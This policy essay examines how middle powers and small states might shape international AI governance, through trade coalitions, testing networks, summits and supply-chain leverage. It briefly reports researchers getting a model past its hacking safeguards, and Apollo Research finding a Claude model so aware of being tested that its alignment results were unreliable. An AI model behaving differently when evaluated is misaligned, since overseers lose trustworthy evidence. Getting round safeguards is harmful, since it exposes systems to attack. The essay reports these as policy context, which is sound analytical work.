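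Members would forbid dangerous AI research at home and let one another check that they comply. They would also control exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of AI services from them. These trade restrictions would apply from the start, and a country could avoid them by joining.

The penalties would grow if an outsider moved on to more dangerous research. Members would first tighten the trade restrictions, then impose broad economic sanctions, and then stop all trade. As a last resort, they could take what the plan calls protective action, treating the most dangerous AI development as a threat comparable to an armed attack and claiming a right to defend themselves against it.

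The agreement would fix in advance which research triggers which penalty, and all members would act at once. This is the best idea in the plan, because a government that has to decide on sanctions in the middle of a crisis will be tempted to leave them to others, and a rival can exploit the hesitation. If the penalty is automatic, the rival knows what to expect and can't as easily avoid it by pressuring one member.

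The last steps are hard to believe. Eleven of the 20 countries on the Call's launch list belong to NATO and rely on the United States for their defence. Estonia would have to cut off trade with the country it expects to help it against a Russian invasion. If Washington did not believe the threat, it would deter no one, but members would still have borne the losses from the earlier restrictions.

If Washington or Beijing did believe the threat, a mistaken accusation between nuclear-armed states and their neighbours could start the war that the agreement was meant to prevent. Members would have to judge from outside whether a foreign laboratory had crossed a red line, since a country that had refused to join would be unlikely to admit their inspectors. An attack would also be hard to justify as self-defence. The UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers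 extend it to an attack that is about to happen, but few would extend it to a training run whose result nobody can predict.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also allows its members to disrupt a foreign project, but it relies on the United States and China to enforce the rules. Amadori and colleagues ask much weaker states to enforce theirs. As with the draft treaty, whether that is reasonable depends on how likely a catastrophe is. The trade measures could be useful whether or not a catastrophe is likely, particularly if the members include suppliers that the leading powers can't quickly replace.

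### When buyers set the rules

Most of the states that want these rules buy frontier AI rather than build it, which invites the objection that they can't dictate terms. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, which does not name the speakers, reports that a policy adviser at a June 2026 meeting in Ottawa said "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development. The adviser thought this was the reason to build a coalition.

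Countries set rules for dangerous products they don't make. In March 2019, after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, Singapore, Australia, the EU and China all grounded the aircraft before the United States did. Singapore builds no airliners, but it had a competent regulator and the right to decide what flew in its airspace, and it acted within two days of the crash.

A government could treat an AI model in the same way, but it would be harder. An airline that grounded its 737s could fly other aircraft, while a hospital that has built its records system around one model may need months to replace it. A ban would also protect Singapore less than grounding an aircraft does, because the model could still write software abroad that attacks Singapore. And a ban would cost the coalition's own businesses more as models improve. If they would lose 40 by going without a model, they would press their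 governments not to carry out a threat that would cost the developer 25.

Events in June 2026 showed how one-sided the relationship can be. After Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, the G7 leaders discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access again, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Other governments wanted the models partly to find weaknesses in their own computer systems before attackers did. It would have been awkward for them to threaten to keep American AI out while they were asking for more of it.

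Macron instead argued that widening access was in Washington's own interest, because nobody would buy American AI that could be shut off at any moment. His argument has some force, since the developers need foreign sales to help pay for their data centres. But it works better as an argument for reliable supply than for safety tests, and it depends on buyers having alternatives. They could turn to European developers like Mistral AI or to Chinese models, but a coalition formed to make AI safer would gain little by moving its members from American models to Chinese ones that nobody had tested either.

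The countries that buy AI have some support within the companies that sell it. Altman told the G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." One of the speakers in Ottawa came back from California with the impression that many people who work on frontier models want middle powers to step in, because they don't trust the American government to act in good faith. This is one advocate's account of private conversations, and employees don't set company policy. But it suggests that a reasonable testing requirement would meet less resistance inside the companies than in the White House.

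So buyers can probably obtain tests, audits and incident reports, which cost a developer little compared with the value of a large market. They are much less likely to obtain a halt to further progress, because that would threaten most of the 100 that the firm earns, and the coalition can offer only the 25.

### Britain or Canada as leader

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. At the Paris meeting he offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has backed the plan. Mediafax's *Șeful Băncii Angliei, avertisment cu privire la Inteligența Artificială* reported that he also wants more international testing and access to the latest American models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026)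 argues that other middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so.

Britain has better technical evaluators than most governments, and it started the series of AI summits. But it produces less than 4 percent of the world's output and has left the EU, so it can't offer or withhold access to a large market. Its record is also uneven, since it refused to sign the Paris summit statement in 2025 and was missing from the Call's launch list the same week Burnham announced his ambition.

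The G20 is an awkward place to lead a coalition from because the United States and China are both members and the group works by consensus. It is suited to a deal that both accept, perhaps on how to define and report an incident. A host who wants that deal will avoid threatening American companies with exclusion. Burnham can try to broker such a deal or to lead a group that acts without the United States and China, but he would find it difficult to do both in the same year.

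Carney has argued for cooperation among middle powers more prominently than most leaders. At Davos in January 2026, he called on them to work together against pressure from greater powers. One of the advisers in Ottawa complained that little had followed. In June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. He has good reason to be careful because Canada sends most of its exports there, and his experience with the digital services tax must have made him more cautious.

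Neither country has the power that would matter most in a dispute with a developer. The European Commission does, because it could order a model off a market of about 450 million people. It would find it harder to assemble a coalition, because three of its largest member states, France, Italy and Poland, did not join the Call at its launch. One practical arrangement might be for the Commission to set the conditions, the British institute to help with the tests, and Canada and others to adopt the same conditions at home. Whichever government led the coalition, the Commission would still have to be willing to exclude an American model.

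## The view that small states serve best as hosts, testers and go-betweens

Singapore has signed the Call for Control, but its ministers rely on being useful rather than on threats to shut models out of their market. They argue that a country of 6 million people gains influence by helping all sides and would lose it by confronting the United States or China.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in 2024 that he gets less pressure because the country sticks to its principles and doesn't take sides, so he can say the same thing in Washington and Beijing (The Star, *‘We do not take sides, we uphold principles’*, 2024). The Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA, 2026) told parliament in February 2026 that seeking one dominant power's protection would make Singapore a vassal state. It wants the country to be "useful, but not made use of". A scholar writing for Harvard's Belfer Center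 explains that great powers give little attention to countries that don't matter to their interests. Singapore should therefore matter to both the United States and China, so that neither wants to make it choose.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, compares AI to aviation in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, but it couldn't run a busy airport without caring about aircraft manufacturing, maintenance and air traffic control. The comparison also supports a tougher policy than hers, because Singapore was quick to ground the Boeing 737 MAX.

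Singapore also has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with everyone. Amazon is investing another S$12 billion there by 2028, Google has committed more than $850 million, and Huawei has a cloud and AI laboratory, according to RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025). These investments make Singapore a natural meeting place, but they also give its government a reason not to embarrass the companies. Despite the investments, the American chip-licensing rule of November 2026 still applied to Singapore. It is impossible to know whether confrontation would have brought something worse.

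A small state can be useful to all sides and still make proposals of its own. In September 2026 Balakrishnan asked the UN to consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, as CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reported. A framework convention sets out principles and institutions first and usually leaves detailed duties for later, as the UN's climate convention did. Balakrishnan thought it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, but he said scientists could start to cooperate on tests and incident reports while their governments still disagreed about the rules.

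### Hosting scientists

Singapore had already tried this in April 2025, two months after the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. It brought together more than 100 experts from 11 countries. Euronews (2025) reported that people from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic attended, and the United States, China and the EU were represented. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who contributed, told Euronews that Paris had left a false impression that people disagree about AI safety. The experts produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a list of the technical problems they thought most worth solving.

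The list has three areas, which officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) explain in *Strengthening global AI Safety*:

- Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is, and helps outsiders check the result.
- Development covers ways to specify what a system should do, design it accordingly and verify that it does so.
- Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when it goes wrong.

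For an AI agent that makes payments for a bank, assessment would mean estimating how often a thief could trick it. Development would include writing down which payments it may make and checking that it makes no others. Control would mean watching its payments and stopping it when they look wrong.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) explains why competitors could agree on such a list. It calls some safety research an "area of mutual interest", because sharing it does a developer little harm and an accident anywhere can hurt everyone. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but cooperate on safety information and standards. Similarly, an American and a Chinese company could share a test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and neither would have to reveal how it trains its models.

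The shared ground is probably narrower than the aircraft example suggests. Bengio and colleagues also say that worries about reliability and security are a leading obstacle to adopting AI agents. If so, the first company to build a reliable agent will win customers and want to keep its method secret. Rivals are therefore more likely to share tests and risk thresholds than techniques that make their products better.

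Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026 to take account of more capable agents and growing misuse, according to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026). The new edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing for harms that developers fail to prevent, for example by repairing software flaws faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. One reason is that models whose weights anyone can download are only about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, so a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model could be available to everyone within a year.

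The participants also agreed on ten principles for managing agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. Their research priorities include hardware that would let a company or state prove it is keeping a promise without revealing its secrets. If it works, this hardware would help with the verification problem that every treaty proposal has faced.

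The exchange needed few staff. The 2026 edition lists seven people in its secretariat, with four from IMDA, two from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI and one from the Future of Life Institute. Trust is harder to find than staff, yet the steering committee had five members from Chinese institutions, four from American ones, three from Singapore and two from Canada. The contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Huawei, which is under American sanctions.

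Governments were less evenly represented. Contributors came from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, the EU's AI Office and a research institute under China's industry ministry, but the list of affiliations includes no American government body. The exchange therefore connects Chinese researchers with American companies and academics more than with the US government. Contributors from Huawei or OpenAI also don't commit their companies to anything, and Bengio and colleagues stress that the Consensus is not a policy document.

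### Hosting governments

Switzerland will host the next AI summit, the fifth in the series, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its government has put Fabiola Gianotti in charge of the preparations. She ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, so she has experience of getting many governments to pay for and run one institution. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs, a small sum for a meeting of world leaders. The government will accept sponsors but promises that their money won't influence the agenda.

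The host's main power is to choose what the meeting is about. Switzerland has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and will prioritise AI as a source of prosperity for all and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. This returns safety to the agenda after a New Delhi declaration that never used the word. A summit about safe use could leave out what happens inside AI laboratories, but the Swiss government has deliberately kept the programme open enough to respond to new developments, so it could still add the subject.

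Other groups are trying to influence the programme. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) describes a round table with Swiss officials in April 2026 and 55 written submissions. A series of "Road to Geneva" events will lead up to the summit.

Switzerland prepared its bid with India and plans to work with the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Such cooperation could keep a proposal on the agenda from one summit to the next. Ministers planned risk thresholds in Seoul, for example, but omitted them in Paris. But a host also has a reason to weaken the summit's declaration, because people will judge the summit partly by how many leaders sign.

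### Organising other small states

Singapore convened the Forum of Small States at the UN more than thirty years ago. The forum now has about 108 members, according to *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations Office* (2026). That is more than half the UN's membership, but the forum is informal and does not vote as a bloc.

Singapore also published an AI Playbook for Small States with Rwanda. RSIS describes it as a compilation of the members' AI strategies. A ministry with two AI specialists can use it to learn what similar countries have tried. But national strategies mostly concern how a country uses AI at home, so the playbook is little help against a dangerous model built elsewhere.

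Singapore chairs the working group on AI governance of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional association. The group has written a guide to AI ethics and extended it to generative AI, which produces text and images. Singapore also organised two exercises in which people from across Asia, including China and India, tried to provoke unsafe answers from AI models in the region's languages.

Teo has said that she keeps her counterparts interested by starting with cyberattacks and with problems that voters already complain about, such as abusive AI images, because otherwise the conversation "may feel too theoretical". This is sensible, but the organiser of a large group has to spend most of the meeting on what members care about, and few of them list loss of control first.

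The region's governments also differ in what they can enforce. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned at a panel in New Delhi that standards have no effect without an agency to apply them, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

This work costs little money but takes years of diplomats' time. Singapore chaired a UN working group on digital security from 2021 to 2025. *Rules governing tech can’t be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*, in The Straits Times, reported that Balakrishnan cites the group as proof that a divided world can still agree on norms. The group also produced a directory of officials whom other governments can contact during a cyberattack. A similar list for AI incidents would help the governments that the American-Chinese incident channel leaves out, though nobody on it would have a duty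 to answer.

### Testing without the weights

A small state can also test models itself. The network of AI safety institutes that leaders announced in Seoul has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, from Britain's technology ministry (DSIT). The new name drops the word "safety", as the American and British institutes had already done.

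The members have run three joint exercises. An early one, described in the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The largest, whose results were published in July 2025, dealt with AI agents. Britain led a part on hacking, and Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

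In Singapore's part, two models worked as agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, with some 1,200 simulated tools. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people then checked the judgements in their own languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives the main results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks handled safely in English | About 40% |
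| Model A in its best language | About 57% |
| Model B in its best language | About 35% |
| Best result in an earlier exercise, on conversation | About 99% |
| Cases in which the AI judges disagreed with people | About 23% for one judge, 28% for the other |

The results suggest that a model can be safe in conversation and much less safe when it acts. The gap is uncertain because the models and topics differed between the exercises, and the testers had deliberately given the agents few safeguards. In most languages the AI judges were more lenient than people. This finding may be more useful, because developers increasingly use AI to check AI.

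In the hacking tests, doubling the amount of text an agent could use brought almost no extra successes. But the agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so the tests may have understated their abilities. A government that wanted to rely on another country's test would need to know this.

A small institute can take part because the members divide the work. Kenya wrote new tasks, translated the material into Kiswahili and checked the answers. None of this required a large data centre or the weights of a closed model. An institute with the same access as any customer can, for example, check whether a model's safeguards work in its country's languages or whether a hospital's AI assistant leaks patient records. Singapore's institute specialises in testing whole systems of this kind, which requires the hospital's cooperation more than the developer's.

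If a developer has published the weights, an institute with enough computing power can also retrain the model to see what it would do without its safeguards. Because open models lag behind closed ones, this would show roughly what closed models could do 3 to 12 months earlier. It would reveal much less about whether a particular closed model hides its abilities.

An institute with only customer access to a closed model can't study the model's inner workings, reliably test a version before release or observe how it behaves inside the company. Bengio and colleagues also mention that the evaluation group Apollo Research found one Claude model so aware of being tested that the test results were not reliable evidence of its alignment. To get more access, a small institute needs the developer's permission or a partner that already has such access, such as the British institute.

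Developers can withdraw that permission, which gives testers a reason to be discreet. The network published its results without naming the models. This may help it keep developers' goodwill, but a bank can't avoid Model B if it doesn't know which model that is. Singapore's plan to accredit private testers could help, because a bank could then commission its own test and act on the result.

The network has kept working despite Washington's opposition to global governance. The United States is still a member, but UK AISI does not list the country among the nine participants in the July 2025 exercise. Members completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators at a meeting in Seoul in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute added that testers with little money should first settle which decision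 a test will inform, and start with a light version to see whether a deeper one is worth running.

### The conferences on military AI

The AI summits and the UN's new bodies leave out military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea filled part of this gap with conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each ended with a non-binding text.

| Conference | States endorsing | United States | China |
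|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 on the day, later 45 | No | No |

The positions of the two powers come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). According to a Reuters report published by Dawn as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), China did not endorse the 2023 text either, but press accounts at the time listed it as a supporter. The figure of 45 comes from the list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The list includes Singapore and Switzerland.

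At A Coruña, 85 states attended and fewer than half signed on the day. The text has 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe made some countries hesitate. Others were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", because a government that wants responsible limits also fears being the only one to accept them.

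The signatories included states with more to lose: Britain, France and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, and Ukraine, which was at war. But the signatories left out three of the five main recommendations from the conferences' own expert commission: a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a network of experts.

### What the papers changed

An obvious criticism of these meetings is that they have produced papers but no restraint. There is no public sign that any of them has led a developer to hold back a model or an army to hold back a weapon.

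The Singapore Consensus has prompted some activity around research. Teo said in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026) that donors had offered to fund projects on the list, though she gave no amounts. Singaporean bodies were also working with the UN Development Programme to bring the results into the Global Dialogue. But a research exchange can't supply stronger incentives and accountability, and Bengio and colleagues themselves write that better methods are not enough without them. They also write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods.

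The testing network has a clearer record. Its early exercises showed that small changes in method can greatly alter the results, so the members made method the focus of the 2025 exercise and then wrote joint guidance. The European Commission or a coalition of buyers could use the agreed methods to decide whether a model may enter their markets. The methods restrain no one until a government writes them into law, but the work is still valuable because without agreed methods a developer could dispute any result it disliked.

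The Netherlands and South Korea took the military conferences' ideas to the General Assembly, which adopted resolutions in 2024 and 2025 and scheduled three days of informal talks in Geneva for June 2026. Over the same period, the conferences lost the support of both leading powers. When the Assembly voted in 2025 on the dangers of combining AI with nuclear weapons, every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against, including the United States and China, despite the understanding those two had reached in 2024.

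The two powers have also dealt with each other directly on the most important AI matters, including the incident channel. A Singaporean speaker quoted in The Straits Times' *Small states ‘cannot afford to take sides’* (2025) played down his country's part, saying "we never see ourselves as an interlocutor". Small states seem most useful as go-betweens for scientists and officials, who need somewhere to meet when relations between their leaders are bad.

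Tan Kiat How, another Singaporean minister, wants enough agreement on tests, safeguards and incident reports that "competition does not become recklessness", according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026). Singapore's exchanges and tests were preparation for such agreement, but larger states would still have to adopt the results.

Singapore's record also casts some doubt on the idea that it would lose its position by being firm. In 2025 it passed a law requiring online services to remove harmful images, including AI-generated ones, once someone reports them. American and Chinese companies still sent people to its exchange the following May. A duty to test frontier models might provoke a stronger reaction, since a duty to remove images doesn't threaten anyone's lead in AI. Still, a country can impose some rules on foreign companies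 and go on hosting their scientists.

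## The view that smaller states should secure access and bargaining power first

Britain's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards on Fable 5, an Anthropic model, before the company released it on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using it. Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Britain's help with testing had not protected its access, even though it is a close US ally. Many people concluded that a state should secure access to advanced AI and gain bargaining power before it tries to regulate other countries' companies.

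### The June cut-off

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The company therefore gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations that defend important systems. It sold the public Fable 5, which blocks many requests about hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the dates.

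| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic offers an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | US Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign national may use either model; Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce Department exempts selected American organisations that use Mythos 5 |
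| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins to restore Fable 5 worldwide |

The order came ten days after Anthropic had widened foreign access, but it named only the two newer models, not the Mythos Preview that the organisations in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) were to receive. Other Anthropic models remained available. Customers abroad lost the best product for eighteen days but could use the second best, so the direct harm was modest.

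The legal method worried foreign governments more. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick's letter cited the military intelligence risk, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the order covered every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality at short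 notice, so Americans lost access too.

It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. When a user in Oslo sends a question and gets an answer, the model's weights never leave the American data centre. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a likely government reply, that a foreign laboratory could use masses of answers to train a copy, and finds it weak. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. But a foreign government can't base its plans on winning an American lawsuit, and the order needed neither a new law nor public notice. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

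The order had little justification, at least by Anthropic's account. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to show how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is right, the order denied allies an ability they could already get from China.

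*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. European politicians had already worried about an American "kill switch" for AI, and *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) described the June order as the first time Washington had in effect used one.

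### Four possible worlds

How much another cut-off would hurt a country depends on what else it could use. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think-tank, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that middle powers should plan around two variables. These are the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", which is how far the best systems are ahead of cheap substitutes such as open-source models.

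They call fast progress with a large gap "Chokepoint World". One company or a few build systems that others cannot easily copy, access to huge amounts of compute drives the gains, and the American lead over China grows quickly. The US government then has the reason and the means to keep the best models at home. Judging by their names, the other worlds appear to be fast progress with a small gap ("Transform or Die"), slow progress with a large gap ("Tiered Access"), and slow progress with a small gap ("Adopt for Advantage"). The last two columns of the table are inferences from the two variables, not a forecast.

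| Progress | Gap | Who would gain | What a buyer would need most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | The country with the best developers, and suppliers it cannot replace | Something that Washington wants |
| Fast | Small | Countries whose firms and workers can adapt quickly | The ability to reorganise |
| Slow | Large | The leading developers and their favoured customers | A place among those customers |
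| Slow | Small | Countries that use AI well, whoever made it | Firms that adopt it |

Winter-Levy and colleagues find that controlling a chokepoint in the supply chain, a step with few suppliers, is valuable in almost every future and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most. In Chokepoint World, a country that makes a part the United States can't do without has some protection against being cut off. If cheap models are nearly as good as the best, the country needs that protection less but still has a profitable industry, since developers of cheap models buy chips too.

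The paper's example is Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. It illustrates the value of a chokepoint well but is a poor guide to the odds of getting one, because it leaves out governments that backed the wrong industry at the time. Taiwan also needed decades to gain its position, so a government that starts looking for a chokepoint now might find one too late for when it needed it most.

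Present evidence is mixed. Open models are only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, but if a country's fallback model is a year behind, frontier models can handle tasks about three times as complex at the slower end of the UN panel's estimate of AI progress, and eight times as complex at the faster end. Faster progress can therefore widen the gap in ability even if the lag in months stays the same. Winter-Levy and colleagues also warn that the pace of progress and the length of the lag are linked, because progress that depends on huge amounts of computing would favour the leading country.

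### Joining the American side

A state can try to secure its supply by keeping close ties with the supplier. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative, aims to build secure supply chains for AI, from minerals and chips to data centres and models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counted 24 signatories in September, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. France at first opposed EU membership of the initiative, but the EU joined in late June 2026, around the time of the Anthropic dispute. The dispute evidently didn't persuade European governments to stay out.

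The case for alignment is strongest for a state that faces a serious military threat or has little technical capacity. Chatham House notes that alignment gives such a state advanced technology quickly and spares it much of the cost of development. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that a country could make the relationship more secure by hosting data centres in return for guaranteed access, using American AI so widely that the companies would lose a lot by cutting the country off, and buying shares in those companies. It also expects much of the economic gain from AI to arise outside the United States, because most of what AI needs to be productive is also outside the country.

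A company's guarantee wouldn't have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey its government. Large foreign sales give a company a reason to lobby against such orders. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, also points out that the cut-off harmed the administration's own campaign to export American AI. This may help explain why the cut-off was short. But the first exemptions went to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Fortune (2026). At the end of June, Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its foreign partners could use Mythos 5.

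Alignment may also restrict what else a state can join. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department that called Pax Silica a commitment and said that members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". As Brookings explains, the immediate target was China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which had started in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese organization. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. But its wording doesn't mention China, and a hostile official could apply it to a club of middle powers, or to the institution that signatories of the Call for Control, including Kazakhstan, ask governments to explore.

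### Paying for their own models

Middle powers could instead build a supplier of their own. In February 2026, before the cut-off, ECFR proposed that the EU do this by forming a club with Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would run joint research, look for cheaper routes to advanced AI, and share computing power. The EU plans "gigafactories" with up to 100,000 advanced chips each, and other members would get time on them in return for money and time on their own machines.

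Money is the obvious difficulty. In an interview that Reed summarises, Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who supports the idea, estimates that frontier models for a group of allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. Rich countries could afford that, but five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026 alone. In July the EU opened a tender for its gigafactories with up to €10 billion of public money, and it hopes to attract another €20 billion from investors. Member states also compete to host the machines.

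A joint model would not necessarily be independent either. Japan's Noetra project, backed by 44 companies and organisations, will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips to train models for robots and factories. Brookings acknowledges that this reliance leaves the project exposed to American decisions. The United States could require licences for exports of the next generation of chips, as it did in 2025 for sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China before reversing the decision.

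Brookings therefore recommends a smaller aim, in which countries pool work that needs scale, such as large training runs and testing, and concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and other places where it matters who controls the system. They would also stockpile chips, write software that can switch between models, and keep open models as a fallback. Even this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national schemes could plausibly provide tens of billions. Keeping open models as a fallback would cost less than the other measures, and would have covered most of what anyone needed in June.

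### ASML and the limits of a chokepoint

The Netherlands has no frontier AI developer, but few other governments could do as much damage to American AI plans, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. TSMC uses these machines in Taiwan to make Nvidia's processors. If the Dutch government stopped exports of machines and spare parts, existing factories could run for a while but couldn't expand as planned, and their output would eventually fall.

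The Dutch have used this power mainly at Washington's request. In 2018 they gave ASML a licence to ship one of its most advanced machines to China. American officials objected, and the Dutch government let the licence lapse the following year. In 2023, after talks with the United States and Japan, it began to require licences for some less advanced machines as well. ASML, a Dutch company, lost Chinese orders because of restrictions that the United States wanted.

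The United States has leverage over ASML in turn. The company makes the light source for its best machines in San Diego, and American export rules apply to some equipment that foreign firms make with American technology. If the Dutch refused to supply American chipmakers, Washington could stop ASML from building the machines. A Dutch embargo would also first hurt Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the advanced chips and are among the countries that a coalition of middle powers would most want as members.

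Smaller states' hold over the AI supply chain might not last. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), an earlier paper from the group behind the plan for a coalition against superintelligence, concludes that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the superpowers' AI programmes, but forecasts that the superpowers would build their own supply chains within a handful of years. That may be too short a time to replace machines that ASML took decades to develop, and China has been trying to replace them since it lost access in 2019. But each time a government uses a chokepoint, it gives customers a stronger reason to find another supplier.

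Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should make their mutual dependence with the United States visible, so that it discourages both sides from rash moves. Using these positions as weapons, it argues, would invite a confrontation. Washington could respond with tariffs on chips, conditions on cloud contracts or pressure through military alliances. This advice differs less from Carnegie's than it seems to, since American officials already know what ASML makes, even if the Dutch government never mentions it.

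Quiet leverage has already had some effect. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls on foreign-made chip equipment but exempted Dutch and Japanese exports because those governments had adopted similar controls. The Netherlands kept the right to decide on its own licences, on the understanding that its decisions would roughly match what the United States wanted. Most small states, including Kenya and Norway, have no equivalent of ASML, the Dutch chip equipment maker, and will have to look for weaker forms of mutual dependence, based for example on data centres, minerals or energy.

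### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* makes a more basic objection to allying with a leading power. It assumes that AI will eventually do most AI research. The country with the best AI would then improve it fastest, and its advantage would keep growing until no other country could resist it militarily. A middle power that can't compete may ally itself with one of the leading powers and hope that its patron wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager".

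For the wager to succeed, the patron must reach superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war with its rival. It must then choose to respect its ally's sovereignty, even though it would be strong enough not to. If each of these four conditions had an independent 80 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be only about 41 percent. In reality the conditions are not independent, and some conflict, because a patron that rushes to win is more likely to lose control or alarm its rival. The ally has little influence over any of them.

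The fourth condition is the least familiar. The United States now protects and supplies its allies partly because it needs their bases, markets, chip equipment and support against China. Rendall and colleagues write that a decisive advantage from superintelligence could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". Under anarchy, where no state rules the others, even the strongest state benefits from having allies. A state with overwhelming power could replace much of what they offer. A country that had lent it land for data centres or restricted exports at its request would then have no way to make that state return the favour.

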